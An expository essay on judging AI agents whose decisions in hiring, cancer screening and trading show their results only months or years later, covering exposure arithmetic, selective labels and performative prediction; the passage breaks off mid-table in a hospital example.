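# Delegating decisions to AI agents when the results come late

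## Decisions whose results come late

AI agents are programs, most of them built around a large language model, that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions with little supervision. Organisations and private investors now give them work that people used to do. Some of this work involves decisions that nobody can judge right or wrong when they are made, such as whom to hire, what to buy or how to design a piece of software. The outcome that would show whether a decision was right may come months or years later, be known for only some decisions, or never be clear enough to judge by.

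Suppose a company advertises a job in customer support and 200 people apply. An agent ranks the résumés and passes the top ten to a recruiter, who interviews those applicants and hires one. The recruiter can detect some faults in the ranking the same afternoon by shuffling the résumés and running the agent again. If the ranking changes, something other than merit has influenced it. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, found this fault in all four models it tested. Each picked the stronger of two résumés significantly more often when the stronger one came second, and two of the models picked the weaker one more often than not when the stronger came first. Auditors lack a large body of résumés with a known true ranking, so Castleman (2026) built a test set in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* and found that many models could not consistently select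 the more qualified candidate's résumé.

A better résumé does not guarantee a better employee. The new hire starts work some weeks later. After a month the company knows whether that person has stayed, after six months it may know how a probation review went, and after a year it has a year's work to judge. Only about then could anyone say that the agent had put forward a poor choice. Nobody will ever know whether the applicant in eleventh place would have done better.

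The employee's performance over that year is a *late result*, an outcome that shows whether a decision was right but comes long after it, or never becomes clear. An *early measure* (also called a proxy or surrogate) is something people can observe soon after the decision and use in place of the late result. Vendors tend to advertise early measures. Workday, which sells personnel software, lists in a datasheet for its recruiting agents a 97% reduction in the time to schedule interviews, a 54% increase in recruiter capacity and a 44% decrease in cost per hire. These are real benefits if the figures hold, but the figures would be the same if the agents picked the wrong people. Zhao and Wei (2026) make the same distinction in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of the research on such systems. They write that a gain on a company's stored data is evidence about the task tested,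 not proof of better hiring or job performance.

### Agents, delegation and verification

Fields define AI agents differently. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 deployed products, required four properties: autonomy, the ability to pursue complex goals, direct interaction with an environment through tools, and enough generality to adapt to new tasks. A program that only ranks applicants would probably not be general enough to qualify. It fits better under Zhao and Wei's narrower definition of a recruiting agent as a system that keeps track of a case, gathers information through tools and adapts its next step to what it finds.

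The loop in which agents work matters more for late results. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides it into three steps: gather context, take action, and observe the outcome. A coding agent can complete the loop in seconds by running the program's tests. The hiring agent gathers context and acts, but the outcome is a year away, so at best it observes an early measure, such as which candidates the recruiter chose to interview.

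*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, treats *delegation* as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as dividing up work. *Verification* is the check that the agent did what the person delegating wanted. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, checks are strongest where the state of the world is structured, such as in database fields, test results and transaction receipts. Goals such as treating a person fairly or choosing an informative experiment generally can't be reduced to one such check. A task can also have a good check that nobody can run yet, which is usually the case when results come late.

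### Three measures of a prediction

Many of these decisions rest on a prediction, and three measures describe how good a prediction is. For example, suppose a company has already hired five people, and an agent gives their chances of doing well in the first year as 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. A year later, the people given 0.9 and 0.6 have done well and the other three have not.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case. Two successes and three failures make six pairs of one success and one failure. The agent ordered five of them correctly. In the sixth, it gave the failure 0.8 and the success 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

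Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be true. If the company reads any score above 0.5 as a recommendation, the agent recommended three people and two did well, so its positive predictive value is 67%.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The five scores average 0.56, but only 40% of the people did well, so the agent was too optimistic. Five people are too few to judge calibration, though. A proper test would be, for example, whether about 80% of all the people with scores near 0.8 succeeded. Calibration can change while AUROC stays the same. Halving every score would not change their order, so AUROC would remain 0.83, but the average would fall to 0.28 and the agent would be too pessimistic. It would also recommend nobody, since the highest score would be 0.45.

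Positive predictive value also depends on how common the true cases are. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial. AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers (its sensitivity) and cleared 98.5% of women without cancer (its specificity). The trial's figures imply about 8 cancers per 1,000 women. Screening would catch 6.4 of them and raise a false alarm for about 15 other women, giving a positive predictive value of roughly 30%. If only 2 in 1,000 women had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 10%.

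The measures also become available at different times. Doctors examine every woman they recall, so they learn the positive predictive value soon after screening. Sensitivity requires a count of the cancers that screening missed, which take up to two years to appear. The same delay affects AUROC when it has to include cases the system did not flag.

### Four ways a result can be late

| How the result is late | Example | Typical delay | What people still cannot tell |
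|---|---|---|---|
| Late but clear | A cancer missed at screening | About two years for each woman; nearly five from the first enrolment to a published trial | Little, once follow-up ends |
| Late and noisy | The returns of an investment strategy | A figure every day, but often a decade or more before it separates skill from luck | Whether a good year was more than luck |
| Seen for only some cases | A hire | A month for early departures, about a year for performance | How the rejected applicants would have done |
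| Never comparable | A software design or research plan that lost out to another | None: the result never comes | How the rejected plan would have turned out |

In the MASAI trial, an AI system sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two and marked suspicious findings. It was a predictive model with a fixed role, not an agent in the full sense, but its errors took as long to appear as an agent's would. Gommers and colleagues randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, then had to wait for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next round. The results, published in January 2026, showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with the standard reading by two radiologists. Each woman's result is clear, but comparing two methods takes a great many women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*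 reports "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 against 93, but the trial's confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did so, but it did not establish a reduction.

Investment returns are almost the opposite case, since they can be measured every day but mean little for years. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) ran trading agents built on six models through three past periods of the US stock market. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, more than half the gap between the best and worst models in the 2026 period. In 91 runs, Wang found no significant alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what the market and the investment style contributed.

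The arithmetic behind the wait is short. The t-statistic, the usual measure of whether an average differs from zero, equals the yearly excess return divided by its volatility, times the square root of the number of years. Price Action Lab, a trading blog, recounts an example from the finance professor Kenneth French: a manager who beats the market by 5% a year with 20% volatility needs (2 × 20 / 5)², or 64, years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Fading makes matters worse, because the evidence dries up along with the edge. *Certified Alpha Capacity* (2026) derives the shortest half-life that an exponentially fading edge can have and still allow reliable confirmation:

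h = 2 ln 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / S²

S is the initial ratio of excess return to volatility. The two numbers in brackets correspond to a 5% significance level and 90% power, which is the chance of detecting an edge that exists. With S at 1, which is a very good strategy, the half-life must be about 12 years. With S at 3, it must still be 1.3 years.

Results from actual portfolios partly support this. In *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026), twenty years of returns were enough to distinguish the study's preferred portfolio from a conventional mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds, but not quite enough to distinguish it from a fixed 50/30/20 mix. AI trading agents, however, are judged largely by their profits over hours to days. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 user-funded agents that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days.

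A firm sees job results only for the applicants it hires. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with an AI voice agent or a human recruiter. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. The registered study plan, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), ran from March 2025 to May 2026. But an offer is an early measure, and longer follow-up cannot show how rejected applicants would have performed in the job. The performance of those hired can also depend on the ranking, since a manager may give more help to a hire who came with a high score (a performative effect, where a prediction changes its own outcome).

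A software team that picks one architecture learns over several years how it performed, but not how the alternative would have performed. A laboratory that spends three years on one line of research has the same problem. If the work succeeds, the line it abandoned might have succeeded sooner, and if the work fails, the other line might have failed too. Waiting longer does not help, because the alternative was never tried.

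### Matching independence to the task

Most advice on delegating to agents amounts to matching an agent's independence to the stakes of the task, how easily it can be reversed and how well it can be verified. In the full version given by Tomašev and colleagues, sending an email calls for tighter control than drafting one because sending is irreversible. Software can check a mathematical proof, but they argue that open-ended research needs either an agent that has already earned trust or expensive oversight. They would give an agent more authority as it builds a record, starting with spending caps and mandatory supervision and moving towards minimal intervention. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) predicts that verifiability will also limit autonomy in finance, however capable agents become, and that the limits will be tighter when the stakes are higher.

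This is sensible advice for repairing a software bug, where the tests run in minutes, but it gives much less guidance on the hiring agent. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task, and none of them is the time between finishing it and knowing whether it went well. *Duration* is how long the task takes to carry out, which may be seconds for a ranking. *Verifiability* is the difficulty and cost of checking, which seems to assume that anyone willing to pay for a check could always do it now.

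One proposed remedy for tasks that are hard to verify is "contract-first decomposition", in which the delegator hands over only work that can be checked precisely and keeps splitting the rest until every piece can be. A company that splits hiring this way can verify that the agent read every résumé, confirmed every licence and booked every interview. But someone must still judge who will do the job well, and the company learns whether that judgement was right no sooner than before.

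Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that errors may surface long after a task is marked complete. They propose that the agent post a bond, that the work count as successful unless the delegator challenges it within a set dispute period, and that errors found later still lower the agent's reputation. This could work well for a delay of weeks. But the dispute period would have to last a year or more for a hire, and 64 years for French's fund manager. Until it ended, the agent's reputation, and the authority that comes with it, would rest on tasks that nobody had yet had reason to challenge.

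More formal versions of the rule have the same gap. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) lets an agent act alone when the probability that its action meets all the agreed conditions reaches a threshold, which rises with the severity of the action. If one of those conditions is that the hire turns out well, the probability has to be calibrated against the late results. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for mixed teams of people and agents, moves agents between levels of autonomy according to recorded error rates, which assumes that errors show up in time for someone to record them.

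Refusing to delegate until the results are in may seem cautious, but it is also a decision, and its results come just as late. A health service that kept two radiologists on every scan until January 2026 learned whether that had been wise on the same day as any service that had switched early. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much to hand over and how much to check. A worker who overestimates the AI's chance of success delegates too much, and quality suffers in more cases, while underestimating it leads to more manual work and loses some of the gains. Without results, neither mistake corrects itself. Holdbacks (cases kept from the agent for comparison, or payment withheld until results arrive) and staged commitments (authority granted in steps as evidence comes in) are attempts to act sensibly in the meantime.

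Human decision-makers also have to wait for results. French's example concerned a human manager, the radiologists in MASAI's control group waited as long as everyone else to learn what they had missed, and a recruiter who ranks 200 applicants by hand also waits a year for a result, and gets it for only one of them. An established method often has past results that a new agent lacks, but these count in the method's favour only if someone kept and reviewed them.

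## How much is decided before the results mean anything

A company that hands hiring to an agent keeps hiring while it waits for results. *Exposure* is the number of decisions an agent makes before enough results exist to judge it. It depends on how many decisions the agent makes a month (λ), how many months each result takes to arrive (D), and how many results a judgement needs (n). The agent makes its nth decision after n/λ months, and the result of that decision arrives D months later. By then the agent has made this many decisions:

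exposure = λ × (n/λ + D) = λD + n

The loss from choosing a bad agent is this exposure times the agent's excess error rate (how much more often it errs than the method it replaced) times the loss from each error.

Suppose 10% of a company's hires fail within six months when recruiters choose them, and the company wants to know whether an agent has raised the figure to 12%. The usual formula for comparing two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, is:

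n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 sets 80% power, which leaves a one in five chance of missing the rise. For a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 12%, n is about 3,800 hires in each group. At 200 hires a month, the agent takes 19 months to make them, and the last result arrives six months later, about 25 months after the start. By then the agent has made about 5,000 hires, and about 100 more of them fail than would have failed under the recruiters. If each failure costs $10,000, the extra failures cost about $1 million.

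The same calculation for other failure rates gives a less obvious result:

| Agent's failure rate | Results needed | Months until judgement | Hires made by then | Extra failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 14,700 | 80 | 15,900 | 159 |
| 12% | 3,800 | 25 | 5,000 | 101 |
| 15% | 680 | 9 | 1,900 | 94 |
| 20% | 200 | 7 | 1,400 | 140 |

The company needs only about 200 results to detect an agent that doubles the failure rate to 20%. That agent still causes more extra failures than one that raises the rate to 12%, because the company makes 1,200 hires during the six-month delay however bad the agent is. With instant results, the 20% agent would cause about 20 extra failures instead of 140, while the 12% agent would still cause 77. Rules for stopping early can reduce n but not D.

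These figures assume that the company already has results for 3,800 hires its recruiters made. Without those results, it would have to split its hires between the agent and the recruiters, and at 100 a month each it would wait 44 months. If it knew the recruiters' failure rate almost exactly, about 1,900 results from the agent would be enough, and the wait would fall to 15 months. A small company that makes ten hires a month would need 32 years.

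The formula also assumes that results are independent, which is often false. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* found that trades opened on the same day tend to succeed or fail together, and that treating them as separate evidence made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Reaching a given margin of error therefore takes about six times as many trades as the formula suggests. A similar problem arises with hires who start in the same month and face the same recession, but its size is unknown until someone measures it.

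### How long an investment record must be

In investing, returns arrive every day, so D is close to zero and nearly all the exposure comes from n. A manager's *information ratio* is their yearly excess return divided by the volatility of that return, and the t-statistic is this ratio times √years. French's manager had a ratio of 0.25 and needed 64 years to reach a t-statistic of 2. A manager with a ratio of 0.5 needs (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years.

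Sixteen years is optimistic, because about half of such managers will still have a t-statistic below 2 by then through bad luck. An 80% chance of detecting the skill at the 5% level requires a record of (2.8 / 0.5)², or about 31, years.

The same formula gives a 95% interval after one year that extends about 1.96 either side of the measured ratio, for a total width of 3.9. Wang found the same width by resampling the returns of 26 trading-agent runs and computing their Sharpe ratios (return above cash, divided by volatility). A typical run's alpha, its return beyond what its market and style exposures explain, had a standard error of 7.2% a year, so an agent would need an alpha of about 14% in a year to show significant skill.

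Scoring individual decisions instead of whole years gives more information from the same record. Wang compared each of 9,101 buys and sells with the S&P 500 over the next five trading days. The average decision lost 0.10% against the index, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.30% to a gain of 0.09%, so these agents had at most a very small edge over that horizon. This measure is useful but early, since a purchase meant to pay off over two years may look bad after a week.

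### What a few weeks of live trading can show

The best-known contest between AI traders is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. In its first season, six models each traded $10,000 of real money on a cryptocurrency exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that each model received current and past prices, trading volumes and technical indicators, and chose its own trades. When the season closed on 3 November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had $12,231, DeepSeek had $10,489, and the other four had between $4,126 and $5,799, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports different losses for those four but the same two winners. It also reports that both winners had doubled their money by 27 October, a week before the end. Anyone judging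 them then would have seen gains of 100%, but they finished with gains of 22% and 5%.

The next round, Season 1.5, had four competitions. xAI's Grok 4.20, entered anonymously, won with an average gain of 12% and made money in all four, according to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes what is probably the same round, in which eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks in each of four contests and only six of the 32 results were profitable. If it is the same round, Grok produced four of those six. That suggests skill, but the four results are not independent tests, because the same model traded similar stocks under four sets of instructions.

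After two weeks, or 1/26 of a year, even a manager with an information ratio of 1 could expect a t-statistic of only about 0.2, and would need a ratio of about 10 to reach 2. A contest with many entrants will also usually produce a winner with an impressive return. Business Standard reports that the blog Flat Circle tallied 11 trading contests and found that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two.

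Longer contests have the same difficulty. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) gave ten models US$100,000 each to trade currencies, precious metals and a stock index at live prices, though it did not specify whether the money was real. After six weeks, returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek. The school warned against treating six weeks as a definitive measure of investment ability. More than a year after Alpha Arena's first season ended, what its two seasons had tested was still an open question in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

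Both HKU Business School and *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a 50-day live test of 21 models, found that models with high scores on other benchmarks did not necessarily trade better. This may be true, but such short contests would probably give the same result even if it were false. If luck accounts for most of the differences in return, returns will correlate little with anything, including real ability.

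A few weeks can, however, show how agents behave and whether they are losing money quickly. Business Standard reported that Grok placed 158 trades in one contest while Qwen placed 1,418 under the same instructions. Nof1 found that fees dominated the results of early runs because the agents traded too often. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* used less than seven weeks of trading to show a fault in the later trading system it describes, where most agents traded simulated money at live prices. The agents typically borrowed to the same level, five times their stake, in both calm and wild markets, which is a fault whatever the returns were. The paper could not identify the good agents, though, because an agent's rank in one period had almost no correlation (0.018) with its rank in the next. In one comparison, moving an identical agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned a loss of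 $88 into a gain of $21.

### When the model is replaced

An agent's record comes from a particular model with particular instructions and tools. Replacing the model, which happens often, normally resets the count of results to zero. The first season of Alpha Arena used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the end of Season 1.5, a month later, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 had replaced them. HKU Business School started its test in April 2026 with GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes three versions from each developer in about half a year. The system in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* ran a Qwen3 model until March 2026, and by July almost all the active agents in the same company's next system used Qwen3.7-plus. These dates show how soon users move to a newer version, not when the developer withdraws the old one, which may remain available for much longer.

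If the hiring company changed models every three months, it would retire each one before its first six-month result arrived. A model used for a year would make 2,400 hires, and the company would have results for 1,200 of them by the model's last day. Those results would be enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 10% to nearly 14%, but not a rise to 12%. The other 1,200 results would arrive over the next six months, after the company had stopped using the model.

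Models that share a brand name do not share a track record. Qwen led both Alpha Arena's first season and the HKU test, but with different models, Qwen3 Max and Qwen3.5 Plus. DeepSeek came second in one and last in the other. A new model also cannot catch up on live results because, as Wang points out, it can never trade the days on which earlier models built their record. A test on past decisions gives it a record immediately but has its own problems.

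Part of the old model's record may carry over to a new model that makes nearly the same decisions. If the company gives both models the same past vacancies and they choose the same candidate for 98% of them, their failure rates on those vacancies can differ by at most two percentage points, even if the new model's choice turns out badly every time they disagree. With 90% agreement the limit is ten points, which is too loose to be very useful. Some models also change their own decisions when given the same situation again. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* had models choose a trade three times in the same situation, and Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, while two Qwen models did so in 90–95%.

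A record may also carry over if it depends mostly on the software around the model. *When Agents Trade* (2025) ran four agent designs with different models in live markets and found that the design affected results more than the model did. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* replayed 416 real trading situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in decision quality. But all three chose trades about as well as chance, and models with no skill at a task will look interchangeable. The result is therefore weak evidence that they would be interchangeable at hiring or diagnosis, where one may be better than another.

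The safest thing to carry over to a new model is a rule that the software enforces regardless of the model, such as a spending limit or an automatic order to sell after a 2% loss. A rule written into the instructions is less safe, because it works only if the new model follows it. Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna held far less in stocks when told to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets. A company can check in a day whether a new model follows such a rule, but it still has to wait for results to learn whether the rule was a good one.

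### How much to delegate and how much to check

In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a worker delegates a task to an AI system with probability d and puts effort s into checking the output. If the worker succeeds with probability p_w, the AI succeeds with probability p_a, and checking catches an AI error with probability φ(s), the chance of success is:

p = (1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

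The task can succeed in three ways: the worker does it alone, the AI does it correctly, or the worker catches an AI error and then does the task properly. The worker weighs the chance of success against the effort of working and checking. For any given level of checking, the worker's net benefit changes linearly with d, how often they delegate, so it is best to delegate either always or never. A small change in a worker's ability to check can therefore switch them abruptly from doing the work to handing it over.

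In the paper's example, a worker can harm an employer by making a sensible choice. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker, and 26 units more to the employer. Suppose the task would take the worker 2 units of effort. By delegating it without checking the result, the worker loses 0.1 × 14, or 1.4 units, in worse results but saves the 2 units of effort, for a net gain of 0.6. The employer loses 2.6 units in results and saves only 0.6, because it bears 30% of the worker's effort, so it ends up 2 units worse off on each delegated task.

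A more reliable AI can make this worse. If its success rate rises to 70%, any worker whose effort costs more than 0.7 units gains by delegating without checking, down from a threshold of 1.4. The employer still loses unless that effort costs more than about 4.3 units.

The paper also fits the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician alone got 44.7% of cases entirely right, the AI got 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's help got 39.5% in about a third less time. The fitted model implies that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. The gap between 44.7% and 39.5% is two X-rays, so the example illustrates the method but is poor evidence about clinicians.

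In the model, the worker catches errors immediately and redoes the task before anyone relies on the result. Suppose instead that some errors cannot be seen yet, so checking catches only a share v of the errors it would otherwise catch. The benefit of checking falls in proportion, but checking takes as much effort as before. With the paper's numbers, a worker with a checking ability of 0.5 and an effort cost of 2 stops checking and delegates everything once v falls below about a third.

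Finding an error late is also less useful. A company cannot redo last year's hire under last year's conditions. It can only learn that the AI is less reliable than it thought, and it needs enough results to be convinced of that. Until then the loss recurs, so a loss of 2 units per task over an exposure of 5,000 tasks adds up to 10,000 units.

### Agents with different values

An agent may also have different aims from the person delegating, as a financial adviser who earns fees does. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) weighs this difference against the accuracy of the agent's beliefs and its *reach*, meaning the options open to it. The paper proves that trusting an agent with every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. The agent would have to share every preference between two options that the person would have after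 learning exactly what the agent believed and valued. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less alignment, because better information can outweigh different aims.

A decision-maker's *loss* is the average amount at stake in the decisions it gets wrong, whether it accepts bad options or rejects good ones. In one example, Alice may open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. She always opens it, and her loss is 1.67. Bob first learns one value that the box does not hold, but he decides by his own payoff, which is randomly either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers. His loss is 1.75, so Alice should keep the decision. The gap of 0.08 already combines the excess error rate and the loss per error, so multiplying it by the exposure gives the total loss from delegating wrongly. By the sample-size arithmetic used for hiring, detecting this gap from results would take about 54,000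 decisions from each of them.

Another example from Herrmann and colleagues seems to contain a mistake. The box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Bob again learns one value it does not hold. They conclude that Alice should pay him a fixed $50 to decide whether to open it. But the best use of his information is to open the box only when −$400 is ruled out. This happens a quarter of the time and then yields $117 on average, so the information is worth about $29, and Alice should pay no more than that. The principle still holds, since she would gain by paying an imperfectly aligned agent $20.

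An agent's access to more options can matter more than its accuracy or alignment. In a third example, Alice can open three boxes and averages 0.67 per box if she opens only those with a non-negative expected payoff. Bob has the same beliefs and values but can open two more boxes, which raises the average to 1.90. Alice could let him keep up to 1.23 per box and be no worse off. But she has a record only for the three boxes she could open, so she can't directly compare his decisions on the other two with her own.

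## Results that are missing or changed by the decision

Some decisions never get a result, and sometimes the agent's prediction changes the result. Both problems are common, and the arithmetic of exposure doesn't account for either. A company never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, and a doctor who acts on a prediction may change the patient's outcome. Collecting more results solves neither problem, so a company could wait the full 25 months to judge its hiring agent and still reach the wrong conclusion.

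### Results for accepted cases only

*Selective labels* are results that exist only for the cases a decision-maker accepted, treated or hired ("label" is the machine-learning term for a recorded outcome). Suppose 200 people apply to a company, half with strong résumés and half with weak ones. Recruiters interview all of them and hire 60:

| Résumé | Applicants | Hired | Hired and succeeded | Success rate among hires | Success rate if the company had hired everyone |
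|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 60% |
| Weak | 100 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 30% |

The company never sees the last column. In its records, people with weak résumés succeed more often than people with strong ones, although among all applicants they are half as likely to succeed. The recruiters hired someone with a weak résumé only after an outstanding interview, and the records leave out the interviews. An agent trained on these records would prefer weak résumés, and if it hired without interviewing, only about 30% of its choices would succeed.

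*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that a lender learns whether someone defaults only if it approved the loan and the applicant also accepted the terms. Researchers often fill such gaps by assuming that rejected cases would have turned out like similar accepted ones. In the hiring example, they would assume that 80% of the rejected applicants with weak résumés would have succeeded, when the true figure is 24%.

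*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) recovers the missing results under two conditions. Among people with the same record, acceptance must be unrelated to how they would have turned out, and people with every kind of record must have some chance of acceptance. Human recruiters tend to break the first condition because they notice things that the data leave out. Delegating to an agent that decides only from recorded data fixes this, but if the agent rejects everyone below a fixed score, it breaks the second condition, because nobody like the rejected applicants ever gets a result.

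De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, likewise argue that the standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker saw. They propose filling in some of the missing results where experts consistently agree. If experienced recruiters nearly always reject a certain kind of applicant, their agreement can be used in place of the missing result. This helps when the experts are right, but it also copies any mistake they share.

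Without such assumptions, the company can only calculate a range for each group's success rate. Of the 100 applicants with weak résumés, 8 succeeded and 90 were rejected, so the group's true success rate lies between 8% and 98%. For strong résumés, it lies between 35% and 85%. The ranges overlap, so the company can't tell which group is better, and ten times as many applicants in the same proportions would not narrow either range. Outside knowledge would narrow them. For example, if the company knew that at most 40% of the rejected weak applicants and at least 40% of the rejected strong ones would have succeeded, the weak group's rate would be at most 44% and the strong group's at least 55%.

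Retraining an agent on its own accepted cases can make it worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example that fits a lender whose applicants would all repay. Nine in ten applicants belong to group A and the rest to group B. The model has a single setting, and raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for B and lowers it for A by the same amount. The lender accepts everyone when the setting is zero, but only B when it is any higher. Because everyone in B repays, retraining on those cases raises the setting to its maximum. The lender then continues to reject the 90% of applicants who are in A, although they would all repay, and its records show only repaid loans.

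They propose training on the accepted cases as they are and assuming the worst about the rejected ones, within the known range for each one's chance of repaying. For a simple linear model, the error this can add in one round of retraining is at most proportional to the share of rejected cases times the average width of their ranges. In lending experiments, the method performed nearly as well as retraining with every result available. A real lender would still have to find ranges it could trust.

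### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Judges decide millions of times a year whether to jail a defendant before trial or release them. The decision depends on what the defendant would do if released, and nobody finds that out for defendants who stay in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines whether an algorithm could choose better than the judges. It uses the fact that cases are assigned to judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others.

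Suppose lenient and strict judges each see 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judges release 900, of whom 135 go on to offend. The strict judges release 800, of whom 104 offend. The researchers take the 900 people the lenient judges released and have the algorithm pick the 100 riskiest to jail. Because all 900 were actually released, the researchers know which of them offended. If 40 of those 100 offended, then 95 of the other 800 did, nine fewer than among the 800 the strict judges released. The release rates have to match because jailing more people reduces offences before trial even if the judge picks them at random.

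Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without increasing crime. The comparison needs several assumptions:

- Lenient and strict judges must see similar defendants. If the harder cases go to the strict judges, they will look worse than they are.
- A judge must affect what defendants do only by jailing or releasing them. If strict judges also attach tougher conditions to release, the comparison mixes up the two effects.
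- The judges must be trying to prevent the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge who cares mostly about violent crime may look careless about missed court dates.

The method can also show only what would happen if the algorithm jailed some of the 900 defendants whom lenient judges released, not what would happen if it released any of the 100 whom even those judges jailed. A human judge had already decided to release the 900 and may have noticed things that the algorithm could not, so the comparison tests an algorithm working after a lenient judge, which may do better than the algorithm alone.

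A company could use the same method if it randomly assigned applicants to several recruiters who differed in strictness. But if it replaces them all with one agent and one cut-off score, it no longer has a lenient recruiter to compare with. To learn about the people below the cut-off, it would have to accept some of them anyway, for example by choosing them at random.

### Predictions that change the outcome

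In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. In their example, a bank thinks that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, a model with settings θ tries to predict data from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction, deploying the model produces its own distribution D(θ), which describes the people and outcomes that appear once decisions follow from that model. The *performative risk* is the model's expected loss (its average prediction error) on that distribution:

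PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ)

An *optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all the models available, where each model is scored on the data that its own deployment would produce. A *stable* model is the best predictor of the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A stable model may not be optimal, because a different model might have a lower performative risk if it were deployed instead.

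Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. For one kind of coin, the chance of heads is 0.5 + μ + εθ and the model predicts 0.5 + θ, so ε is the strength of the performative effect. The other kind is the mirror image. With μ at 0.2 and ε at 0.1, the results are:

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance once deployed | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
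| Trained on data from before deployment | μ = 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| Stable | μ/(1 − ε) = 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Optimal | μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The optimal model exaggerates how lopsided the coin is. The exaggeration adds some error, but a bolder prediction also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which reduces the error by more. Making outcomes easier to predict would be a strange goal for a hospital's model, since the easiest patients to predict may be those who are certain to die.

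Retraining the first model moves its prediction from 70% to 72%, then to 72.2%, and each round removes nine-tenths of the remaining gap. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges in this way, to a single stable model, if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves up around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that number is 0.5, getting within 1% of the starting distance can take seven rounds. If results take six months to arrive, seven rounds take at least three and a half years. The theorem also assumes that the same model would produce the same data no matter when someone deployed it, which seems doubtful over several years.

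### Self-fulfilling predictions

Suppose a hospital treats all 200 of its patients with a serious disease. It then adopts a model that predicts 100 of them will do well and 100 will do badly, and it stops treating those predicted to do badly, to spare them a harsh treatment. Of those 100, 40 would survive with treatment and 10 without it, so 30 more die.

| | Doctors treat everyone | Doctors treat only those predicted to do well |
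|---|---|---|
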